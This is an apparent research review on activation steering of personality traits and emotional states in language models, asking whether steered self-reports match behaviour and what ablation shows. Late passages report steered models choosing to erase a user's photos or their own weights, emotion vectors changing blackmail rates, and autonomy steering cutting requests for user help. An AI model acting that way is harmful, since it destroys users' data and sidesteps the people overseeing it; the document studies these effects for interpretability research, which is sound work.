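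Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, paired statements that are about equally desirable. Two language models rated the desirability of 98 statements from 1 to 9. An optimization procedure then selected 30 pairs, each with statements about two different traits and ratings no more than 0.18 apart. Nine models answered as 50 invented people, once honestly and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. Those instructions shifted scores a great deal on ordinary rating scales. The shift was much smaller with the matched pairs, and the scores still largely recovered the assigned personalities.

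Pairs are harder to score. If each choice earns one point for the chosen statement's trait, 30 pairs always yield 30 points. If steering then makes the model choose the extraversion statement in six more pairs, the other four traits lose six points between them, even when nothing about them has changed. Okada and colleagues avoid this with a statistical model in which each statement has its own appeal and the choice depends on the difference in appeal. Researchers who steer one trait and measure spillover with simple counts would find side effects created by the format.

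Pairs also need to appear in both orders. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) found a small preference for the second statement in one study (3.6 percentage points) and almost none in another. In both studies, the winner depended on the order in nearly 9% of pairs. A steering vector could enlarge such a preference. Okada and colleagues' format has a further weakness because the model answers on a scale from 1 (the left statement is much more accurate) to 7 (the right one is), so steering it toward high numbers also steers it toward the right-hand statement.

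### Free text and blind judges

Open-ended answers can rule out a bias toward particular rating digits, because the model doesn't choose a digit or option. In *Don't Ask*, a judge model compared two responses to the same message, one steered toward a state such as happiness and one steered away from it, and picked the one that expressed the state better. The responses were shown in random order. Across eight models and four states, the judge chose correctly between 63% and 97% of the time, with a median of 82%, compared with 50% for guessing.

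A judge can still mistake a sociable tone for sociable advice. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, had a judge score unintended changes separately from the intended behaviour. Vectors extracted from final responses could move a model toward the intended option or tone but also make it dismissive or less engaged. Vectors extracted from written reasons for acting one way or the other did this less.

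The judges that score the answers also need checking. Gao and colleagues had three language models score 918 steered and unsteered answers by a fixed rubric and took the median score for each answer. Two people who did not know the experimental conditions then rated 180 of the answers, and a third settled disagreements. The multiple-choice and open-ended tests sometimes supported different conclusions about the same vector.

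The prompt matters as much as the judge, because a prompt such as "How would you describe yourself at a party?" is a questionnaire item without the rating scale. A model could answer it enthusiastically without being more outgoing elsewhere.

### Reading a direction's favoured vocabulary

Researchers can also check the vector itself for a token bias, without prompting the model. Applying the unembedding matrix to the steering vector, a method known as the logit lens, gives the vector's dot product with each token's row, which shows which tokens the vector directly favours. Suppose the row for "5" minus the row for "1" is (0.4, 0.2, −0.2). For the earlier example vector v = (3, 4, 0), the dot product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so adding v once would raise the log-odds of 5 against 1 by 2 if no later layer acted on it.

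The example leaves out the model's final normalization, which rescales each coordinate before the matrix is applied. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports normalization weights from about −1 to 81.5 in a Gemma 2 model, so omitting this step can completely change the ranking of tokens. *SV-Detect* (2026) describes readings from a single layer as noisy and relies only on patterns that recur across layers.

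The method sometimes gives clear results. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) found that a vector for safe behaviour favoured words for caution in several languages, but the vectors for its other tasks could not be interpreted. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), vectors extracted by prompting a model to hold a value favoured words for that value, while vectors extracted from the model's unprompted expression of the value favoured a more diffuse set of words. Most trait directions come from prompting, so an extraversion vector may well favour words like "party".

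Such favoured words can account for much of a vector's success. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91, across five models, between a logit-lens measure and how well different concepts could be steered. Finding "5" and "agree" near the top of an extraversion vector's list is good evidence of response-token bias. Researchers can then subtract this component and steer again, much as Kocielnik and colleagues did with a set of shortcut directions. A list without these words is much weaker evidence that the bias is absent, because the logit lens follows only the direct path to the output, and later layers can turn a vector whose list contains no digits into a strong preference for 5.

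### Endorsing a meaning

An extraversion vector passes all of these tests if the steered model endorses "Am the life of the party", rejects "Don't talk a lot", still does both when 1 means agreement, prefers extraverted statements to equally flattering ones, and tells a blind judge that it enjoys crowds. Response-token bias could not explain these results. But a vector that only makes the model endorse statements with a sociable meaning would also pass, because the form of the answer varies across the tests but the model always has to say which description fits.

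The endorsement may not be about the model. In *Don't Ask*, a model's ratings of its own state were associated with its ratings of the user's state almost as strongly (0.27 to 0.38 in standardized units) as with its ratings of the assistant in the third person (0.31 to 0.44). Those conversations involved no steering, but the associations suggest that a steering experiment could also have the model rate "The user is the life of the party." If steering raises that rating as much as the self-rating, the vector has changed how readily the model calls anyone outgoing, whereas a rise in the self-rating alone would mean that the vector has changed something about how the model describes itself.

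## Does a direction that changes self-report also change behaviour?

A steering vector can pass every test of answer format and still change only how a model describes itself. But if a direction realizes a trait, steering along it should change behaviour as well as questionnaire scores. If a person agreed that they were the life of the party but stood silently in the corner at every party, we would look for an explanation of their answer other than extraversion. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this for risk-taking and found that vectors built from descriptions of a risk-taking person made their models describe themselves as bolder but had almost no effect on the risks the models took.

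### The same vector in two settings

The researchers measured behaviour with two tasks that psychologists use to study people. In the Columbia Card Task, a player faces 32 face-down cards. Gain cards earn points, but turning over a loss card ends the round with a large penalty. The model reads how many loss cards there are and what the cards are worth, then states how many cards it would turn over. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, every pump adds money to a balloon, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the player then loses the money. The model states in advance how many times it would pump. The score on both tasks is the log-odds that the model picks a number in the upper half of the range, such as more than 16 cards.

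These are limited samples of behaviour, since the model only names a number. One could almost call "How many cards would you turn over?" another self-report item. If anything, that similarity should make it easier for one vector to change the model's answers on both the task and the questionnaires.

The researchers measured self-report with the Big Five Inventory, whose items never mention risk, and DOSPERT, a risk scale on which respondents rate how likely they are to do various risky things. They put the questionnaires and the tasks in separate prompts so that a model's answers to one could not influence its answers to the other. They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Ministral 3 8B.

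Kocielnik and colleagues extracted vectors by nine methods, which fall into four families:

- Task instructions (two methods). One contrasts commands such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible" with commands to be cautious. The other contrasts stated intentions to seek gains or avoid losses in the task.
- The model's own choices (two methods). These sort game situations by how many cards or pumps the model chose, and contrast the high half with the low half.
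- Risk dispositions (three methods). These use descriptions of a person, such as someone who goes skydiving without hesitation, and never mention the tasks.
- Big Five profiles (two methods). These describe someone open, outgoing, careless, disagreeable and calm, a profile that goes with risk-taking in people, and never mention risk.

They added each vector to the middle layers once with α = 1 and once with α = −1, and called the difference between the two results the vector's swing. They measured α in standard deviations of the activations along the vector, and recalculated the standard deviation for each task so that the added vector had the same relative size in every task.

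Swings are hard to compare between models because some models respond more strongly to any vector. On the card task, swings varied ten times as much in Qwen as in Ministral. The researchers therefore injected eight random directions into each model and divided every swing by the standard deviation of the random swings, the control standard deviation. If this is 0.04, a swing of 0.1 is 2.5 control standard deviations and a swing of 0.2 is 5. An effect clears the threshold if it is more than 3.5 control standard deviations from the random average, in the intended direction. This threshold comes from the t distribution for eight directions, and about 99% of random directions should fall within 3.5 control standard deviations of the average. Each effect is an average over 20 variants of the set-up, with different system prompts, layers and wordings of the contrast.

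Random directions are a much easier control to beat than label-shuffled vectors, so a vector may beat them without being very specific. If it fails to beat them, though, it has done no better than noise.

### Descriptions change the answers, choices change the conduct

The table shows each family's median effect, in control standard deviations.

| Source of the vector | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
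|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 on the Big Five Inventory, 33.4 on DOSPERT |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Risk dispositions | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The five methods that describe a person cleared the threshold for behaviour in none of the 40 combinations of method, model and task, but cleared it on the questionnaires in 31 of 40. Vectors from the model's own choices cleared the threshold in all 16 behavioural combinations, but their typical effect on self-report was within the random range. Only task instructions changed both, clearing the threshold in 11 of 16 combinations for behaviour and 24 of 32 for self-report.

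The pattern also holds in raw log-odds, so the choice of unit does not explain it. The own-choice vectors changed behaviour 13.5 times as much as self-report, while the vectors from descriptions changed behaviour 0.06 times as much as self-report.

A low dose doesn't seem to explain why the description vectors had so little effect on behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues raised the dose, α, in steps from 0.5 to 8 and compared each result with random directions at the same dose. The vectors' average effect on behaviour stayed between 0.0 and 1.3 control standard deviations at every dose. A few individual combinations crossed the threshold at higher doses. Some made Qwen more cautious on the card task, the opposite of the intended effect, and others made models bolder, nearly always on the balloon task.

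The balloon task is the weaker of the two measures because models seldom answered it with a bare number. Its log-odds therefore cover only about 4% of the probability, compared with 98% on the card task. This is a reason to give the exceptions little weight and to base the main finding mostly on the card task.

The description vectors had much weaker effects than the same texts used as prompts. When the researchers gave the models the texts behind the vectors as system prompts, the prompts typically had 11 times the effect of the vectors at α = 1. Even at α = 8, the thrill-seeking vector had only about a fifth of the corresponding prompt's effect on self-report and less than a tenth of the prompt's effect on behaviour.

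The researchers calculated what share of each text's total effect fell on behaviour, where 0.5 means equal effects on behaviour and self-report, and a negative share means that behaviour moved the wrong way. For prompts that described a person, the median share was 0.15. They conclude that weak steering doesn't explain the gap, since the full-strength description still acts mainly on self-report. But the share was positive in all 12 combinations of model and description, and a share of 0.15 means that behaviour moved about 18% as far as self-report did. This would fit a state that strongly affects how the model describes itself and weakly affects how it acts. It would also fit a model that treats "Act as if you're someone who…" partly as an instruction about how to play.

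### Is the exception a shortcut?

Vectors from task instructions changed both behaviour and self-report, so they look like the best candidates for a risk-taking trait. But a vector from "Flip as many cards as possible" may do little more than make the model favour large numbers, which would raise the card score without changing the model's attitude to risk.

To find out, Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve shortcut directions. One contrasts "Always turn over many cards" with the same command for few cards. Others contrast large and small numbers in unrelated questions, rating-scale wording with ordinary prose, or agreeing and disagreeing with questionnaire items. They then removed these from each steering vector v before adding it to the model:

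v − Σᵢ (v·qᵢ)qᵢ

where the qᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the shortcut directions. This is the same projection as in ablation, but here it edits the steering vector and leaves the model's own activations alone.

After the removal, task instructions kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour (95% interval 18 to 47%), which was below the threshold at every dose from 0.5 to 8. Removing the directions for quantity caused most of the loss, and removing the rating-scale direction caused none. The direction for turning over many cards had changed the card task more than the risk command had (2.9 compared with 1.9). Own-choice vectors kept 74% of their effect on behaviour. The self-report effects of the other three families fell to 64–66% of their original size, so about a third of each depended on shortcuts.

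The removal may go too far for the task instructions. In the card task, turning over many cards *is* taking a risk, so a direction for turning over many cards overlaps with the policy a bold player would follow. The researchers acknowledge that such cues may be part of the intended policy. Still, the effect is poor evidence for a trait, because a push toward big numbers that contains no information about danger can produce most of it.

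In a second kind of removal, the researchers left the steering vector intact and projected the shortcut directions out of the model's activations at every layer and token, to test whether the steering effect depends on those directions. This abolished the effect on self-report in every family (median −11% of the original), whereas removing twelve random directions left 99%. The vectors contain only a modest shortcut component, but their effects on ratings apparently pass through it. This may not count against the idea that the vectors act on a trait, because the same removal also changed the models' unsteered answers. It may have disrupted the machinery that turns any internal state into a rating, which a real trait would need too.

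The researchers also checked whether vectors that change behaviour share a component with vectors that change self-report, and found very little overlap. Projecting the self-report families out of the behavioural vectors left 92 to 97% of their effect on behaviour. Projecting the behavioural families out of the task-instruction vectors left all of their effect on self-report (102%). The self-report families overlap much more with one another. Projecting out all the other self-report families together left risk dispositions with 7% of their effect and Big Five profiles with 33%.

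### Steering report and conduct in opposite directions

If two vectors change separate things, an experimenter can combine them at will. Kocielnik and colleagues mixed a vector B from the model's own choices with a vector S from descriptions:

(1 − β)B ± βS

They scaled both vectors to length one before mixing them and varied β from 0.3 to 0.7. With a plus sign, the mixture should make the model both act and sound bolder. With a minus sign, it should make the model act boldly while calling itself cautious, or act cautiously while calling itself bold when α is negative.

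Suppose B alone raises risky behaviour by 40 units and self-reported risk by 3, while S alone raises self-reported risk by 9 and leaves behaviour unchanged. If the effects add up, the minus mixture at β = 0.3 changes risky behaviour by 0.7·40 = 28 and self-reported risk by 0.7·3 − 0.3·9 = −0.6. At β = 0.7, the changes are 12 and −5.4. A larger β makes the contradiction between behaviour and self-report easier to see but weakens the effect on behaviour.

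If both vectors instead worked by raising or lowering a single state, this could not happen, because the minus mixture would raise or lower that state, depending on β, and behaviour and self-report would always change with it.

The results were close to the calculation. With the plus sign, behaviour and self-report moved the same way in 91% of cases. With the minus sign, they moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Raising β from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the overall rate from 66% to 87%, while the effect on the card task fell from 42.4 to 8.8 control standard deviations. Contradictions were rarer where B alone also changed self-report. In Ministral, for example, one card-task vector raised the Big Five risk score by 6.5 control standard deviations, and 41% of its minus mixtures produced a contradiction. Another vector raised the score by 1.6, and 85% of its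 minus mixtures produced one.

These percentages are based only on the sign of each change, so a tiny shift in self-report counts as much as a large one. The researchers also chose vectors they knew mainly affected either self-report or behaviour, and left out combinations in which S did not raise the questionnaire score. Including those combinations lowers the overall rate of contradictions from 77% to 70%. The experiment therefore shows that the right intervention can make self-report and behaviour diverge, but not how often they diverge in a model that isn't being steered.

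A plus mixture makes the model describe itself as bolder and take more risks, as the trait account predicts. But the vector is the sum of two parts, which an experimenter can separate by changing the sign of one. So although trait realization requires self-report and behaviour to agree, finding one vector that changes both isn't sufficient to establish it.

### Is risk-taking a special case?

Risk-taking is hard to measure even in people. As Kocielnik and colleagues note, a large human study found that risk questionnaires agreed with one another, but behavioural tasks agreed only weakly with one another and with the questionnaires. Someone who gambles freely may drive carefully, for example. It therefore seems unfair to demand a strong match between self-report and behaviour from models when people don't show one.

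The comparison with human studies explains the lack of a visible effect on the card task less well than it seems to. Human studies correlate differences between people, and noise in the tasks can hide a real relation. The steering study had no sampling noise and applied the same vector for both self-report and the card task. If the vector had raised a general willingness to take risks, even a modest effect on the card task should have been visible.

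The gap between self-report and behaviour also appears without steering. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), an earlier study by members of the same group, reports that giving models a persona made their self-reports more consistent but did not make their behaviour match those reports. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in unsteered models, using 20 prompts that let traits such as boldness show, for instance in how a model recommends restaurants.

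The evidence is more favourable for altruism. *Persona Vectors in Games* built an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5 7B from the model's answers to 50 moral dilemmas under altruistic and selfish instructions. The researchers then had the model play the Dictator Game, in which one player receives $100 and decides how much to give another. The average gift rose from $15 without steering to $55 at a steering coefficient of 3. A judge model also rated the steered answers as more altruistic, so the model's words and conduct shifted in the same direction.

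This result seems to contradict the finding that directions extracted from trait descriptions don't change behaviour. One of Kocielnik and colleagues' methods was almost the same as the altruism study's. It averaged activations over the model's own responses in a bold or cautious persona, and it too failed to change behaviour. But they tested that method only at α = 1 and left it out of the experiment with higher doses. The altruism study used the raw difference between the group averages, which can be many standard deviations long. Dilemmas about donating to charity also resemble the Dictator Game more than a description of a skydiver resembles a card game. So the conflict could be due to the trait, the dose or the extraction material. The altruism study's main experiments also compare steering only with no steering, so they don't show how much a random vector would have changed the gifts.

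The same method gave a different result for forgiveness. Steering toward forgiveness raised the judge's ratings in every game, so an experimenter who looked only at the ratings would have called it a success. But in several games the model's choices became less forgiving. In a Trust Game with a partner who had betrayed it, the steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent smaller amounts, around $30, as a cautious first step.

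Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, found a partial mismatch of this kind after training instead of steering. They trained copies of Qwen3 32B, a model about four times as large as those in the risk study, on documents that described AI users as either helpful or exploitative. The copies trained on the exploitative descriptions reported less trust in people on a questionnaire and sent less money to strangers than the copies trained on the helpful ones, as one would expect. But they still sent more than the original model. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the copies trained on the exploitative descriptions sent less than the original, so the direction of this difference depended on the model.

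### Emotions, longer tasks and extraversion

Several studies steer emotions, which are passing states rather than traits, but they raise the same problem. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, measured self-report by asking steered models to name their current emotion from seven options, and separately measured behaviour by having them play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models' choices shifted, but often unstably, and sometimes in the opposite direction from what people do.

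The self-report check is hard to connect with those choices. When steering was applied to a single layer at strength 1, the steered emotion was the favoured answer at 20 of 88 layers for anger, 3 for happiness and none for sadness or fear. The games used strengths between 0.6 and 1.5 across a third of the layers at once, so we don't know whether a model that changed its strategy under the fear vector would also have reported fear.

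Emotion vectors affect larger models too. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), they found that steering along emotion directions changed the model's preferences and how often it misbehaved. But *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) points out that in their study, happy and sad vectors both made the model less likely to resort to blackmail. If vectors for opposite feelings have the same effect on behaviour, that effect can't be evidence that the model acted on the feeling.

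*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) avoids this problem by checking that positive and negative steering have opposite effects. It compares steering along a good-versus-bad (valence) direction with steering along directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow. In the five models that showed an effect, the valence direction changed choices more than the others did, and its effect reversed most clearly when the sign was flipped. However, steering the text about another character's visits changed the model's choice about as much as steering the text about the model's own visits, so a direction can guide behaviour without being tied to the model's view of itself.

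Another reply to the risk study is that a single decision is a poor test of a disposition, which should show over a longer course of action. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* used 50 scenarios in which the model could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help over as many as five turns. Steering toward autonomy at α = 2 cut its requests for help from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised its use of other tools from 0.30 to 2.10. So steering can change behaviour over several steps, in a bigger model. But the study didn't give the model a questionnaire, so we can't tell whether the model would also have called itself independent.

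Its results for risk were much less encouraging. A linear probe predicted risk calibration from the model's activations about as well as it predicted eagerness to use tools (R² of 0.795 and 0.792), yet only the tool vector made the model use other tools more. As with self-report, predicting a trait accurately from the activations did not guarantee that steering could change the behaviour.

The evidence on extraversion itself is mostly text. Frising and Balcells saw little change in open-ended answers. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), vectors injected into a limited range of layers matched or beat the best prompt on situational questions and on the style of the model's writing. Models fine-tuned for extraversion did well on a multiple-choice questionnaire but worse on those two measures, so a high questionnaire score can overstate the wider effect. Answers to "What would you do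 at this party?" are closer to behaviour than a rating is, but they are still descriptions. A stricter test would count how often the model starts conversations with other agents when its task leaves it free to do so.

### A missing trait, or a poor way of finding one?

Kocielnik and colleagues tested nine methods, and another method might find a direction that changes both self-report and behaviour because it realizes the trait. Their results count most strongly against the usual method, which contrasts descriptions of people. For risk-taking in these four models, that method produces vectors with the effects that the self-description account predicts.

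The own-choice vectors don't behave like a trait either, which counts against treating them as the real trait that the model's self-descriptions fail to reflect. A general willingness to take risks should show up in both the card and balloon tasks, but a vector from choices in one task kept only 7% of its effect on the other. The balloon-task vector changed the balloon score by 1.63 in log-odds and the card score by 0.03.

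The way the researchers extracted these vectors may explain both the poor transfer and the lack of effect on self-report. They sorted game boards by how many cards the model would turn over, and the boards differed in the number of loss cards and the size of the gains and losses. The boards in the high group were presumably more attractive, so the difference between the groups may represent how favourable a board is instead of a liking for risk. If so, steering along it would make the model turn over more cards because the odds look better, but would give it no reason to call itself a thrill-seeker.

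An earlier experiment fits this reading. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) had Gemma 2 9B make 3,000 choices between gambles, used those choices to estimate how strongly it preferred each gamble, and found the direction in its activations that best predicted this preference. Steering with the resulting vectors changed both the model's choices in new gambles and its ratings, from 1 to 7, of how risky 150 everyday events are. A vector derived from words such as "danger" and "safety" hardly affected the choices. When steered toward risk-seeking, the model tended to describe events as less serious, for instance calling the theft of a cable connection a minor offence.

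That is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that one source changes both what a model says about risk and what it does. But the model was rating events, not itself, and a vector that makes things look safer would produce both effects. The two effects also come from different interventions, because choices responded best to steering at layer 39 and ratings at layer 8. In people, we would distinguish a climber who underestimates the danger from one who enjoys it, and only the second has the trait that a risk-taking questionnaire is meant to measure.

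Vectors derived from behaviour in one task sometimes change behaviour in others. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) derived a vector from the Dictator Game and tested it in other games. In the Trust Game, where a player invests money in the hope that a partner will return some of it, average investment rose from 16.4% of the player's funds to 43.2% with α = 1 and fell to 2.8% with α = −1. Answers to three unrelated numerical questions hardly changed, so the vector is unlikely to be simply pushing the model toward large numbers. The 7% transfer between cards and balloons is therefore not a general limit for such vectors. The study didn't include a questionnaire, so it doesn't show whether the model would also have described itself as generous.

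A fairer search for a risk-taking direction would hold the situation fixed. Researchers could present the same board many times, contrast the runs in which the model turned over many cards with those in which it turned over few, and pool such contrasts from several games. They would then test the vector on a questionnaire and on a game not used in the extraction. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) offers a suitable kind of game, in which agents forage for 120 trials and learn the chance of an attack only from experience. The study varied the agents' attitude to risk with prompts that never mention foraging or predators. Suppose a steering vector raised self-reported boldness and also made agents forage in places they had learned were dangerous, without changing their estimates of the danger. Misjudged odds could then no longer explain the result.

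## What does removing the direction show?

Steering adds more of a direction to a model's activations than the model would produce on its own, so its effect may reveal little about how the model answers without steering. Ablation removes the direction to test whether the model's ordinary behavior depends on it. In several studies, ablation changed little even though steering worked well.

### From removal to necessity

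*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general account of deep learning, argues that ablation and steering results are evidence only about the conditions tested. A feature that is necessary on some inputs may be unnecessary on others, where another feature might compensate. Steering may also bypass the computation that normally produces the feature.

Ablation can mislead us in two ways about whether a direction is necessary for extraversion. The model's answers may stay intact even though the direction carried the trait, because the trait also affects them through another route. Or the answers may break down even though the direction has nothing to do with extraversion, because the model can't rate anything without it. For example, without a direction that represents position on a numerical scale, the model might give every personality item a 3 and also rate a mouse and an elephant as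 equally large. Something like this may have happened when Kocielnik and colleagues removed their shortcut directions and steering stopped affecting self-report.

| | Ablation weakens the trait's expression | Ablation changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Addition raises the score** | The direction can produce the answers and the model normally relies on it, either for the trait or for rating in general | The direction can produce the answers, but the model has another route, doesn't normally use this one, or wasn't expressing the trait |
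| **Addition changes nothing** | The model needs the direction, but more of it doesn't help, perhaps because the score is already at its ceiling | There is no sign that the direction matters, unless the layer or dose was wrong |

### A trait with two routes

Suppose a model is given a description of an outgoing character and must answer, as that character, whether it agrees with "Am the life of the party". Without a description, the log-odds of agreeing are 0. The outgoing description raises them by 3 through the trait direction and by another 3 through a second route, perhaps because later layers attend to the word "sociable" in the description. A reserved character's description lowers them by 3 through each route.

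| | Outgoing character: log-odds | Outgoing character: chance of agreeing | Reserved character: log-odds | Reserved character: chance of agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes intact | 6 | 99.8% | −6 | 0.2% |
| Trait direction ablated | 3 | 95.3% | −3 | 4.7% |
| Both routes blocked | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |

Steering the model without a description, by an amount worth 3 in log-odds, raises agreement from 50% to 95.3%, a gain of about 45 percentage points. Ablating the direction also changes the log-odds by 3, exactly half of the description's effect, but lowers the outgoing character's agreement by less than 5 points. An experimenter who compared only the percentages might conclude that the model hardly uses the direction.

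Measuring log-odds won't reveal the direction's contribution if the second route compensates for its removal. Suppose later layers raise the log-odds to 6 whenever an outgoing description is present, however much the trait direction has already contributed. Ablating the direction then leaves the log-odds at 6, and only blocking both routes would reveal that the direction had contributed.

Redundancy of this kind is common in language models. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that disabling a single unit with a clear grammatical function changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount. It attributes this to training, which spreads each feature over many units, and recommends ablating a direction because this removes the feature from all of those units at once. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports the same problem with sparse autoencoders,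 which break activations down into many separate features. Ablating one feature rarely changed the behaviour it was known to be tied to, so the researchers relied on steering, which works even when other features contribute to the same behaviour.

Sometimes a behavior depends on too many features to block by removing a few. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied how a model detects that researchers have added a concept's vector to its activations. As the researchers ablated more of the features that carried evidence of the addition, the detection rate fell gradually, from 38.6% to 13.8% after about 441,000 features. Copying those features' activations into unsteered runs raised detection to only about 10.5%. Together, these results show that no small group of the features was necessary or sufficient for detection.

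Ablating a trait direction avoids part of this problem because it removes what every unit writes along that direction. It leaves in place any copy of the trait along a different direction.

### Zero, mean and reflection

To remove a direction's influence, an experimenter has to set r·h, the activation's extent along that direction, to a value that doesn't depend on the input. This value is usually zero, but it can also be m, the average of r·h across ordinary inputs. A third operation reverses the sign of r·h instead.

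- Zero ablation: h − r(r·h)
- Mean ablation: h − r(r·h − m)
- Reflection: h − 2r(r·h)

Afterwards, the extent along r is 0, m and −r·h respectively. Zero ablation is the same as mean ablation followed by steering:

h − r(r·h) = [h − r(r·h − m)] − mr

The last term steers by −m along the unit vector r. If the trait vector v has length 5 and m is 4, zero ablation includes steering with α = −0.8. Zero ablation removes the differences between inputs, but unless m is zero, it also pushes all of them in the same direction.

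Suppose an outgoing persona has an extent of 6 and a reserved one has an extent of 2, so m is 4. Suppose also that the average rating on extraversion items, after scoring, is 3 + 0.2·(extent − 4).

| Operation | Extent, outgoing | Extent, reserved | Score, outgoing | Score, reserved | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Mean ablation | 4 | 4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
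| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Reflection | −6 | −2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Mean ablation and zero ablation both close the gap between the personas, but only zero ablation lowers the average. The lower average comes from the steering dose, so it isn't evidence that the direction distinguishes outgoing personas from reserved ones. If m had been −4, zero ablation would have raised the average. Reflection reverses the differences between personas rather than removing them and, on average, adds a dose of −2m.

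Zero in activation space isn't necessarily the neutral level of a trait. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes this point about steering in general, and proposes setting the extent relative to the average of known examples, because setting it to zero leaves an unpredictable amount of the behaviour. However, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that in image-recognition networks, setting feature maps to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their averages. A careful study of extraversion would report m and try both zero and the average.

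### One layer or all of them

Ablation at a single layer removes only what earlier layers have written. If the extent along r is 2 at layer 15 and the experimenter sets it to zero there, layer 16 may read the character description again and write 1.5 back. This is why Jalal-Kamali extracted a direction at layer 40 of Llama 3.3 70B but projected it out at all 80 layers. One can get a similar result by replacing every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − rrᵀW, so the model can no longer write anything along r.

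Unlike a naturally occurring state, a steering vector has no earlier text from which later layers can restore it. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested adding a vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later one, leaving in place whatever the layers in between had computed from it. In all 14 cases, the steering effect disappeared unless the vector was subtracted late in the network. Much of the effect first survived subtraction at blocks 22 to 24 in a Qwen model and blocks 18 to 25 in a Llama model. So removing a direction at one middle layer may completely cancel steering but barely affect a persona that the model takes from its prompt.

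Removing the same direction at every layer could disrupt unrelated processing, because a direction that goes with extraversion at layer 40 may do something else at layer 5. Using a separate direction for each layer may avoid this, but in the pain study discussed below it reduced the measured extent by only about 40%, because the direction removed at one layer didn't match the direction measured at another. Measuring the extent after an ablation is useful because a null result may only mean that the removal failed.

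### The Big Five in small Llama models

Sheta's *Not Neurotic Enough!* compares the two interventions on personality most directly, testing all of the Big Five in small Llama models trained to follow instructions. Adding a direction was the only method that reliably both raised and lowered all five traits. Ablation gave partial control at best. Agreeableness and extraversion responded most reliably, while neuroticism was hard to raise or lower. *The Steerable Self*, an earlier abstract of the same work, reports that addition raised a judge's average trait scores by about 25% at the best layer, while ablation produced no reliable shift. It also reports that both methods had their strongest effects at the same layers.

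Ablation could hardly have both raised and lowered scores, so the contrast is weak evidence that the models don't rely on these directions. Replacing r with −r leaves r(r·h) unchanged, so ablating a direction for high extraversion is the same operation as ablating its opposite. On a given set of inputs, ablation can raise the average score or lower it, depending on the sign of m, but not both. If m is close to zero, the average will barely move, even in a model that depends entirely on the direction.

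Ablation's failure to control the trait is therefore weak evidence about whether the models needed the direction. Sheta's results do show that removing a direction may have no visible effect even when adding it works, including for extraversion, one of the two traits that were easiest to steer. To test whether the models needed the direction, one would have to check whether ablation made outgoing and reserved personas more alike.

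### Strong steering and almost no effect of removal

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (*The Pain Axis*, 2026) studied a state instead of a trait, but they found a sharper contrast between addition and ablation. They looked for a direction for pain, defined to include grief and humiliation, in 25 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They took the average activation for five kinds of painful sentence and subtracted the average for five kinds of control sentence, such as frightening or merely negative ones. Then they removed from the result the directions along which the control sentences varied most.

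To test the effect of dose, they added the vector at different coefficients while the models completed 50 neutral sentences, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer, each followed by "I feel:". All the models followed much the same pattern. Negative coefficients produced calm or concerned answers. From 0.5 upward the answers expressed distress, and at higher coefficients they expressed worthlessness and failure. At a coefficient of 3, most models produced repetition or nonsense. Because "I feel:" prompts a self-description, these results alone would be consistent with a vector that affects only self-report.

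The researchers therefore also tested choices. They first fine-tuned three Qwen 2.5 models so that the models no longer automatically denied having feelings. Each model then read what two buttons would do and had to answer with the name of one. The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter model chose the harmful button.

| Harmful button | Other button | No steering | Random vector | Fear vector | Sadness vector | Pain vector |
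|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erases the user's photos | Has no effect | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Erases the user's photos | Switches on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Erases the user's photos | Erases the user's spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
| Erases the model's own weights | Switches on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |

Accuracy on factual questions didn't change. In a further test of four such choices, no more than 5 of 100 additional random vectors matched the pain vector on any one choice. The pain vector was less distinctive when the harmful button was also said to relieve the model's pain, with 22 of the 100 random vectors doing at least as well overall.

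The effect on choices also appeared only in a narrow range of coefficients. At half the coefficient, most choices stayed close to those of the unsteered model. At 1.5 times the coefficient, the model chose to delete the photos rather than do nothing 40% of the time when the delete button came first and 71% when it came second.

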